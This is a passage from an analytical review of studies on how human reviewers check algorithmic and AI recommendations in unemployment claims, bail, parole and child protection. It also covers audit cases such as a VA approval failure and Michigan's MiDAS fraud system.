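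All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, and half thought it saved them time. A department that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought the tool for benefits the trial did not find.

### Did the adjudicators make the drafts worse?

In the first two rows of the table, the model's drafts seemed better than the department's original questions, yet adjudicators who had the model did no better than those without it. It might look as if the adjudicators made good drafts worse. Magesh and colleagues describe the combination of results as paradoxical.

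The paradox comes from using two different comparison groups. Even without the tool, adjudicators in the trial wrote better questions than the department had originally sent. The department had not chosen them at random, so they may have been more skilled than average. They also had no backlog to clear and could see the relevant information in one place. They may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying their work (the Hawthorne effect). A model's questions can easily be better than those written in a rush during an ordinary week and still be worse than those good adjudicators write when they have time to think.

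The last row directly tests whether human review made the model's drafts worse. In this trial, review improved them. Raters strongly preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote with the tool to those the model wrote alone. They also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote unaided to the model's, so the people in this trial were better at the task than the software.

Even the evidence that the model beat the original questions is weak. It comes from 90 comparisons, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Magesh and colleagues say in places that the model "significantly" outperformed the originals, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

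The trial cannot provide a correction rate or a false override rate, because no draft was simply right or wrong. If an adjudicator improved several poor drafts and made a few good ones worse, the raters' average preference would show only the net improvement. No one followed the claims to see whether better questions led to more accurate decisions.

For the same reason, the trial is weak evidence about automation bias. Adjudicators used the model's draft without changes 22 percent of the time and almost completely rewrote it 1 percent of the time. Magesh and colleagues take these figures and the raters' preference for the edited drafts as a sign that adjudicators were neither too trusting nor too sceptical. That may well be true on average, but they did not plant any faulty drafts, so they could not check whether the unchanged drafts were good enough to send. Adjudicators might also edit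 less when they have forty claims waiting.

### The adjudicators who gained

The tool did seem to help some adjudicators. Two said that it often suggested topics they would have missed, while five said that it did so rarely or sometimes. The first two asked about 1.1 more questions per claim when they used the tool, and raters strongly preferred these drafts to the ones they had written without it. Their unaided drafts were clearly worse than their colleagues', but this difference disappeared when they used the tool.

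Magesh and colleagues suggest that AI may help less experienced adjudicators and make decisions depend less on who handles a claim. This is plausible and would matter to claimants, but the evidence comes from only two adjudicators. The very small *p*-value reflects 96 comparisons of their drafts and cannot make up for such a small group. The researchers also grouped adjudicators by what they said about the tool rather than by experience. Someone whose drafts had visibly improved would be more likely to say afterwards that the tool had helped, so the grouping may partly reflect the result it is meant to explain.

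If the pattern is real, the adjudicators who gained most were those who missed topics when working alone. They would probably also have been the least likely to notice if the model had left out an important topic, which would make their review a weaker safeguard. The trial did not test this, because its raters judged the finished questionnaires and not what each adjudicator had added or failed to add.

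The trial found almost no change in how long adjudicators took to draft questions. It did not measure the time to a decision, which could fall if better questions meant fewer rounds of letters. Magesh and colleagues recommend longer trials that would count those rounds, time the decisions and track how many of them people appeal. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* later reported that the project won a national award for its decision to run a randomized trial and publish the findings. Another later article, *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* from Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, is more confident about speed than the results allow. It suggests that "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions" could help other states.

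## Court records of judges who overrule risk scores

Unlike the Colorado trial, court records contain evidence of how decisions turned out. They also cover thousands of decisions by officials for whom a mistake had real consequences.

### From a score to a recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's software adds up points for facts such as previous convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest. It uses the totals to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one estimating the risk of missing court and the other the risk of a new arrest. The software recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of the total, and release for everyone else, sometimes with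 regular check-ins.

The judge receives a report with both scores, the recommendation and some facts that the software does not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from a court officer about a threat to a witness. Judges in this city generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

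Judges could also set money bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail. A judge who does this may not know whether the defendant will be released. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes a Kentucky case in which a judge set Keith White's bail at $7,500. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who did not pay as detained.

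### The missing outcomes

The records show misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) only among defendants whom judges released, so researchers cannot evaluate the algorithm simply by checking how low-scoring defendants behaved. Judges may have jailed the most dangerous low-scoring defendants, which would make the algorithm look better than it is.

Because of this gap, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Angelova and colleagues calculated this range by considering two extremes: that none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and that all of them would have.

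They narrowed the range by using the court's rota. Defendants saw whichever judge was on duty, so among people arrested at the same place and time, the assignment was close to random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants on average. This means the lenient judges' records show how the people whom stricter judges jailed would probably have behaved.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 128 commit misconduct, a rate of 16 percent. For a fair comparison, the algorithm must also release 800, and it would choose those with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 680 of those people, and 85 of them committed misconduct. The other 120 stayed in jail. The algorithm's misconduct rate could therefore be as low as 10.6 percent (85 in 800) if none of the 120 would have committed misconduct, or as high as 25.6 percent (205 in 800) if all of them would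 have.

Suppose that, among low-scoring defendants like these, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct in 12 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 13 percent. If the trend is linear, a judge who released all of them would see misconduct in 14 percent, or 112 cases in 800. The first judge's rate was 16 percent, two percentage points higher. In effect, she jailed 120 low-scoring people, about 27 of whom would have committed misconduct, and released 120 higher-scoring people in their place, 43 of whom did.

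Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation at a range of cut-off scores, which let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. The comparison does not penalize a judge for being more lenient than the software's designers, because if she ranks people by risk as the algorithm does, her misconduct rate will match the algorithm's at the same release rate.

The method depends on extending the line correctly, though the line did not have to extend far because many judges released almost all low-scoring defendants. Angelova and colleagues also tried stopping the line at the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst about every defendant beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, close to the 90 percent in the main analysis.

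### Worse than the algorithm, and often worse than chance

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. The table compares the judges' decisions with two alternatives.

| Who is released | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
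|---|---|---|
| Defendants the judges chose | 83% | 15.9% |
| Defendants the algorithm recommended | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

The last row also gives the expected rate for a court that chooses whom to release by lottery, however many it releases. The algorithm was less than one point better than a lottery because the city released most people. The judges were worse than a lottery on average, and Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69 percent of them were individually worse. That estimate is much less certain than the 90 percent. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 percent.

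Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 and 10 percent figures in the abstract of the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, along with the finding that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4-point and 69 percent figures come from the 2023 working paper.

Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but with more people free, cases of misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants.

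The averages in the table also imply that the judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. If 15.9 percent of released defendants committed misconduct, and the figure would have been 14.7 percent if everyone had been released, then only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have done so. This estimate is very sensitive to error, since an overall rate one point higher, which is well within the margin of error, would raise the 9 percent to about 15. The result is also less surprising given that money bail keeps people in jail for being poor, whatever their risk.

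*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports contrary evidence from a randomized trial in another court, where judges saw a risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. Differences between the courts and the scores may be enough to explain the conflicting results, but the methods may also matter. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so the algorithm could not perform worse than the judge just by being stricter or more lenient. An agency that simply adopted a score's recommendations would not hold the rate fixed, so its decisions could be worse for either reason.

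### What the better judges did differently

Judges' results were fairly consistent over time, which luck alone would not produce. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second.

To find out what the better judges had in common, the researchers divided the 62 into two groups. Judges who were at least 90 percent likely to do worse than the algorithm, based on the data, were classed as low-skill, and the rest as high-skill. The high-skill group therefore included more than the 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm. As a group, the high-skill judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill judges increased it by 3.5.

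Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Neither did a law degree, a past career as a prosecutor, political affiliation or how often the judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics tested and could be a coincidence.

Both groups also treated the facts in the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was very predictive of risk. They were more likely to release people whose files contained warnings that did predict misconduct. After hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges lowered their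 release rate by about 6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges showed no such reaction.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges said they gave less weight than low-skill judges to a defendant's race when setting money bail, and more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The court data fit these answers. Low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with similar risk scores, while high-skill judges more often used supervision and drug or alcohol conditions.

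That last difference makes it harder to tell how well the judges predict misconduct. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. The study can't fully separate the effect of better predictions from the effect of supervision and treatment. The public benefit is the same either way, but an agency trying to copy the better judges would need to know whether to teach prediction or pay for more treatment places.

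### Judges who want something else

A judge who knowingly releases a riskier defendant with children to look after may be weighing risk against other goals, but the decision would look like poor prediction if judged by the misconduct rate. Albright, whose work on Kentucky appears below, defines the legal purpose as setting the lowest bail that will ensure public safety and the defendant's return to court, which already involves a trade-off.

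Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Their results were also similar when they counted only new violent offences, which might be some judges' main concern. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities. Within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education or severity of charge, at least 74 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

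This answer is good for aims that show up in the data but weaker for sympathy toward a particular defendant. A legal ban on considering such things does not prove that judges ignore them. Still, sympathy would have to be very common to explain why so many judges did no better than random selection.

The objection is much stronger in sentencing, where the law allows judges to balance punishment, mercy and public safety. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the introduction of risk scores for sentencing in Virginia. The scores influenced judges. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had other goals, and the scores did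 not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

In simulations, following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. A likely reason for the longer sentences is that youth raises a risk score, while many judges treat it as a reason for leniency. An auditor who counted every such lenient departure as an error would blame judges for applying a principle that the score leaves out. The same problem arises when any agency evaluates its reviewers by their agreement with a prediction, but the law requires them to decide something broader.

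### Recommendations as protection from blame

Reviewers may also follow a recommendation they doubt because it protects them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to separate this effect from the effect of the information in a score. Kentucky's pretrial officers already gave judges a risk level (low, moderate or high) by telephone. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. The state still calculated the levels the same way, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant.

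The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. If judges had used the software only for its predictions, their decisions should not have changed. Some of the increase may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that they had already been doing so in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes to the recommendation itself a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions for defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

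Her explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the legislature's advice. Without that advice, jail is safer for the judge's reputation, because nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well, a gap in the data that also troubles researchers.

Albright did not measure fear of blame directly, and other explanations would fit. Judges may have felt they should defer somewhat to the legislature, or disliked having to give a reason for each override, even though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. In her summary for the Minneapolis Fed, she refers more broadly to a change in the downsides of certain decisions, which could include these. Judges also still required money or detention in about half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise, so they were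 far from obeying it blindly.

Elections provide some support for the idea that blame affects whether judges follow risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants barely changed, which suggests that public scrutiny made these judges more compliant without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

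McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe the problem mathematically. In their model, the recommendation acts as a default, and a mistake costs the judge more if she departed from it. Let *J* be the cost of jailing someone harmless, *R* the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct, and *B* the extra blame if the software had recommended jail. The judge then releases a defendant only if she puts the risk of misconduct at or below

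*J* / (*J* + *R* + *B*)

If *J* is 1 and *R* is 4, a judge who faces no extra blame releases anyone whose risk is 20 percent or less. If the extra blame, *B*, is 5, the limit falls to 10 percent. She will then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 15 percent, even though her estimate already takes the software's advice into account. Anything she knew that the software did not has no effect on the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that software should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is unsure, so that people can act freely on what they know.

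Their model assumes that the judge interprets her own information correctly, but the bail study suggests that most judges do not. If a reviewer's overrides are mostly random error, fear of blame could improve accuracy by discouraging them. It does the most harm when it deters the skilled minority from overriding or keeps any reviewer from reporting a plain factual error.

### Parole officers who chose closer supervision

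A study of parole in Georgia is more favourable to overrides. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people whose risk scores were near a boundary between two supervision levels. Parole officers had placed 1,254 of them under closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, and 941 under lighter supervision. Closer supervision was associated with a three-year rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. Lighter supervision was not associated with a significant difference in rearrest.

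Closer supervision might reduce rearrests for almost anyone, so the result does not establish Assamidanov and Powell's conclusion that officers were good at identifying people who needed more attention. To show that officers chose well, they would have to compare the officers with an algorithm that gave the same number of people closer supervision, much as the bail study compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates.

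The officers also did not choose people at random. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked riskier people for closer supervision, so the true benefit is probably larger than their estimate. People who received closer supervision did have more convictions for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime, all of which could make rearrest less likely. The adjustments account for some of these differences, but not for anything an officer noticed that the database did not record. The finding on lighter supervision may be more useful to an agency, because it suggests that officers could save some effort without a large rise in crime, though a small rise remains possible.

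### Trained judges and under-trained reviewers

Bail judges are an imperfect test of what happens when reviewers lack training. All 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city had been trained in the scoring system, which is more than many reviewers of government software get. Yet *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, calls bail judges "mostly untrained", and some of the 62 had no law degree. The study of the 62 judges had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show how much worse, if at all, untrained reviewers would have done. It does suggest an agency cannot identify good reviewers by their qualifications or years of service, although with only 62 judges it could have missed a modest benefit of experience.

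Lack of feedback may be part of the reason, as it was for the passport officers. If a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to a different judge, and a jailed defendant provides no feedback. Judges do see the occasional violent crime by someone on release, but the low-skill group seems to have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Angelova and colleagues recommend regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. They did not test whether this helps, and it would still leave out defendants who were jailed needlessly.

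A bail judge also has to predict a person's behaviour better than a formula based on thousands of past cases, which is much harder than spotting a misread pay stub like Ruth's. The finding that 90 percent of these judges made their software's decisions worse therefore can't be assumed to apply to benefits reviewers. It is more relevant to officials who review other forecasts, such as the chance that a claimant will commit fraud or a parent will harm a child. They too have a few minutes, a score and a handful of extra facts, and most will seldom learn whether they were right to disagree.

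## Field studies in child protection

Studies of child-protection staff are much more favourable to human judgment than the bail records. When someone calls a US hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to send an investigator. They cannot visit every family. A missed case can end in a child's death, while a needless visit can traumatize a family and use up time that another child needed.

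### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, met on weekday mornings to discuss new reports. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in randomly chosen households, but saw no scores for the other households.

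The score estimated how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. This likelihood ranged from under 0.5 percent for a score of 1 to 48 percent for a score of 20. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the new report. Staff did not have to consult or follow the score, but their notes show that they looked it up in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

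Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could distort less easily than the agency's own files. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The share of children investigated stayed at about 30 percent, so the improvement did not come from investigating more families.

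The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated fall was 29 percent in an earlier version of the paper, and the current estimate has a *p*-value of 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them.

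Other results make chance a less likely explanation. All six measures moved in the right direction. When a technical problem hid the score from teams that should have seen it, the children fared about as well as those in the comparison group. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not.

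### Better choices without following the score

Teams that could see the score seem to have prevented injuries by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by investigating more of the high-scoring children. A child's chance of being investigated barely varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it.

The best evidence for this comes from the children whom teams decided not to investigate. When teams could not see the score, the uninvestigated children with the maximum score of 20 later had hospital records almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average. When teams could see it, the difference was about 0.1. So when teams saw the maximum score and still decided not to investigate, the children on average came to little more harm than others in the trial. This comparison involves few children (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests that these overrides were mostly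 sound.

When staff had the score, their notes were somewhat more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that relate a current concern to a family's past. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving staff the effort of piecing together a long history, which left them more attention for what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The researchers could not rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded staff to consider the family's history.

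### What the algorithm might have done alone

The trial compared staff who had the score with staff who did not. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires staff to investigate some allegations regardless of the score and forbids them to investigate others that lack a legal basis. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had been used to select the 30 percent of children with the highest scores for investigation.

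The researchers started with the comparison group, whose teams had decided without the score. They sorted the children by the decision the staff made and the decision the algorithm would have produced.

| Staff decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm assumed under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | The harm that occurred |
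| Investigate | Do not investigate | The harm that occurred, as if losing the visit did no damage |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred, minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

The third row favours the algorithm because it counts no harm from the visits the algorithm would have cancelled. For the fourth row, the researchers tried a range of assumed benefits from a visit. Staff with the score did better than this generous version of the algorithm unless a visit reduced harm by at least one standard deviation, when the two did about equally well. A benefit that large is implausible, since children whom the agency placed in foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation.

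Even so, the difference between staff with the score and the generous algorithm was within the margin of error. The estimate supports the claim that review did not make the algorithm's decisions worse, and makes it fairly likely that review improved them. It does not firmly establish the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation". The third row would also stop favouring the algorithm if investigations harm some families, because cancelling those visits would then help the children.

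The algorithm was also poorly suited to the job. It predicted placement in foster care rather than who would benefit from a visit, and it used no information about the new allegation. Software that could read the hotline worker's notes might have done better alone. Grimon and Mills regard the narrow set of inputs as a possible strength because it left staff with a clear contribution to make, but it also means that staff were being compared with software that lacked the most important document in the file.

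The researchers needed fewer assumptions to compare whom each method would investigate. The algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff did, but there was no sign that it would have reduced harm to those groups more than staff with the score did. The score seemed to correct a bias among staff. Without it, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when staff had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

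### A second trial, in Northampton County

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors used the score alongside the standard case records to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for those at lower risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

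Both trials indicate that officials can do better with a score than without one, but the officials seem to have used the score differently. In Northampton, they directed more help to the children the software rated most at risk, while in Colorado they did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care is away from the home that prompted the first report, so some of the decline could result directly from the extra placements. Later reports also depend on who sees the child. In the Colorado trial, the score had no clear effect on later reports even though outcomes in hospital records improved. The Northampton trial compared supervisors with and without the score, so it does not show whether supervisors who had the score did better than the score would have done alone.

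### When a fault produced the wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that gives hotline screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher, the tool flagged the case as a "mandatory" investigation, which a screener could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so a family with a long record could look like one with none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what screeners had done when the tool showed them a wrong score.

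Screeners often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and to about 30 percent of the others. The extra visits seem to have been justified, since after investigation the agency provided services in more than half of the cases in this range that had been scored too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

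The screeners could judge a case without realizing that the software was broken, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's true history. Many had also learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. Unlike the laboratory participants, they could check the software's output against other evidence, as a benefits reviewer can by opening Ruth's pay stub.

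Screeners did not ignore the tool, although ignoring it completely would also have avoided its errors. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that after the tool arrived, the share of the highest-risk cases that screeners sent for investigation rose from 65 to 77 percent, while the share of other cases fell from 61 to 49 percent. The paper's counts imply that about 69 percent of the cases that should have carried the mandatory flag appeared without it, yet screeners investigated these about as often as the cases that did carry it. Most of the cases missing the flag still had fairly high scores. The tool may also have made screeners pay more attention to family history generally, which would fit Grimon and Mills's explanation of their results.

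The later paper also identifies a problem with the comparison. Among cases with the same true score, screeners were more likely to investigate those displayed with too low a score than those displayed correctly. A misleadingly low score is unlikely to make a case look more urgent, so the fault must have affected cases that were more serious in other ways. The study is therefore good evidence that screeners did not follow the scores blindly, but it is not a reliable measure of how often they corrected errors.

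The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory flag and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, which suggests some ability to spot false alarms. But Fogliato and colleagues compared wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged ones and found signs that the flag had prompted unnecessary investigations. With only 41 wrongly flagged cases, they could not tell whether this was automation bias or chance. If it was automation bias, requiring screeners to get a supervisor's approval to disagree with the flag may have contributed.

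### Smaller and shorter-lived effects

Other evaluations found that risk scores had much smaller effects. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a randomized trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. Grimon and Mills report that this trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but had too little statistical power to detect effects on children. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and because the researchers randomized teams by day, a family reported twice could move from one group to the other. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the tool did not benefit children.

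*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of that county's meetings, covering 207 reports, and found only two in which a score changed the decision. Staff did not question scores that matched what they already thought, usually explained away those that didn't, and dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative. This resembles selective adherence, although the transcripts show staff defending their judgment of a case, not prejudice against a group.

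Some of the staff's explanations were sound. They pointed out that the software had no data on the current allegation, or that a social worker was already helping the family. Others were guesses. The staff had received three hours of training, some admitted they had not read the materials, and the difference between the records they could see and those the software used was "largely lost" in their discussions. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so the transcripts cannot show which overrides were right.

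When teams saw the score may help to explain the contrast between the two Colorado counties. In Douglas County, teams looked at it after reaching an initial decision, so it could only confirm or challenge a view they already held. Teams in the county that Grimon and Mills studied saw it before they deliberated, when it could still influence their discussion. No trial has compared the two arrangements in child protection.

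Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where a technical limitation let teams see scores only in the morning. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some families to a less intrusive kind of inquiry. These effects shrank over time and did not appear for higher-risk reports. Vaithianathan leads the research centre that built the Colorado tools, but a bias in favour of such tools would not explain this modest result.

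*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) examined the tool used in Allegheny County. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Accuracy rose for children whom the county investigated but may have fallen slightly for the others, and part of the gain later disappeared. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined the tool's effect on the gap between Black and white children. An earlier version of that study found that the gap narrowed, but Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the county's gap over the first 17 months.

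### What these reviewers had

In the two most favourable studies, by Grimon and Mills and by De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff had important information that the software lacked. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, and the Allegheny screeners had both the call and the correct records. Extra information isn't enough by itself, since most bail judges also had information their software lacked and still did worse than it did. But a missing allegation, or a value wrongly recorded as zero in a family's record, is a large and specific gap that staff can fill.

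Staff were also free to disagree with the score. The Colorado tool never recommended a decision, so staff had no default to approve, and nobody faced a penalty for ignoring the score. Its designers had trained staff with examples of cases that the score should not decide, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no record. Allegheny made disagreement harder for flagged cases, but screeners and supervisors still declined to investigate about a third of them.

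The Colorado teams discussed each case until they agreed. Discussion may have helped them catch individual mistakes, but every team in the trial worked this way, so Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with people working alone. They found no clear difference between larger and smaller teams in how much harm was reduced. Allegheny's screeners took calls individually and still corrected many errors, so reviewers do not seem to need group discussion to catch errors.

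The effect of experience is the hardest to determine, because none of these trials randomly assigned cases to more or less expert staff, and Grimon and Mills had no data on the workers' backgrounds. They describe agencies like this one as relying on workers with "limited experience and high turnover". Their trial may therefore show that people can use a score well without long experience if their team includes a supervisor and has the right information, but it can't show how an under-trained reviewer would do alone.

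An abstract published by the American Economic Association reports that child protection investigators' skill at protecting children rises quickly in their first few years and then levels off. The finding concerns the general work of investigators, who visit families, and not their response to software. Still, it differs from the finding for passport officers, whose years of service did not predict their accuracy.

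*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared hotline screeners with different levels of experience who used a risk score. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Closer agreement does not prove automation bias, but De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who have only worked with a score would have caught Allegheny's errors. If they would not, an agency's protection against such errors could weaken as its senior staff leave, even if the software and the rules for reviewing it stay the same.

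## Records of deployed systems and their failures

Agencies can count how often reviewers override deployed software, but the override rate does not show how many errors the reviewers missed. Suppose two offices each review 100 recommendations and correctly change two. In the first office the software was right 98 times, so the reviewers fixed every error. In the second it was right 80 times, so they fixed two errors and approved 18. Both offices report an override rate of 2 percent, and only re-examining the cases would reveal the difference.

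An auditor can determine whether reviewers improve on the software alone by examining only the overrides, but must also examine a sample of the recommendations they accepted to find out how many errors they let through.

A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows that an agency can go a long time without noticing that nobody is checking its decisions. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands of Decisions* (2025) describes an employee in Philadelphia who gave final approval to about 85,300 disability claims in three years, 19 times the national average for the job. The employee averaged 4.7 minutes per claim, while colleagues elsewhere took about 21. Auditors re-examined 32 of the approvals and found at least one error in 27, though some errors were procedural and did not affect benefits.

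Colleagues had prepared these decisions, but the same thing could happen with AI recommendations. The employee met the agency's quality standard throughout because quality staff checked only about three cases a month, less than 1 percent of the work. Senior managers noticed in 2023 how fast the employee worked, but the audit began only after a hotline complaint. By then, the employee was completing enough claims to meet more than a third of the office's target.

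### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify possible benefit fraud. The system decided some cases on its own and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

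| How the agency first decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals. Michigan Public's *State refund for unemployment insurance debacle "a drop in the bucket"* calls those accusations "completely false". They were false as accusations of fraud, but the agency maintained that most of the people had been overpaid without intending to cheat.

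The figures cannot establish that investigators roughly halved the error rate, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer. Investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud, or a different mix of suspicious circumstances. The table also leaves out every case that an investigator cleared, since only a finding of fraud could later be reversed.

The published reversal rate of 44 percent could arise whether investigators corrected most of the computer's errors or none of them, as two hypothetical groups of 1,000 referrals show. In the first, 850 people are innocent of fraud, matching the share of the computer's own findings that were reversed. If investigators clear 732 of them, or 86 percent, and keep all 150 true cases, 44 percent of the remaining findings will be wrong. In the second, only 440 people are innocent and investigators clear nobody, so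 44 percent of the findings will also be wrong.

The later review was also imperfect because the agency was judging its own work, sometimes with information that had not existed at the time of the original decisions. The agency also excluded 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal, which may have differed from the rest.

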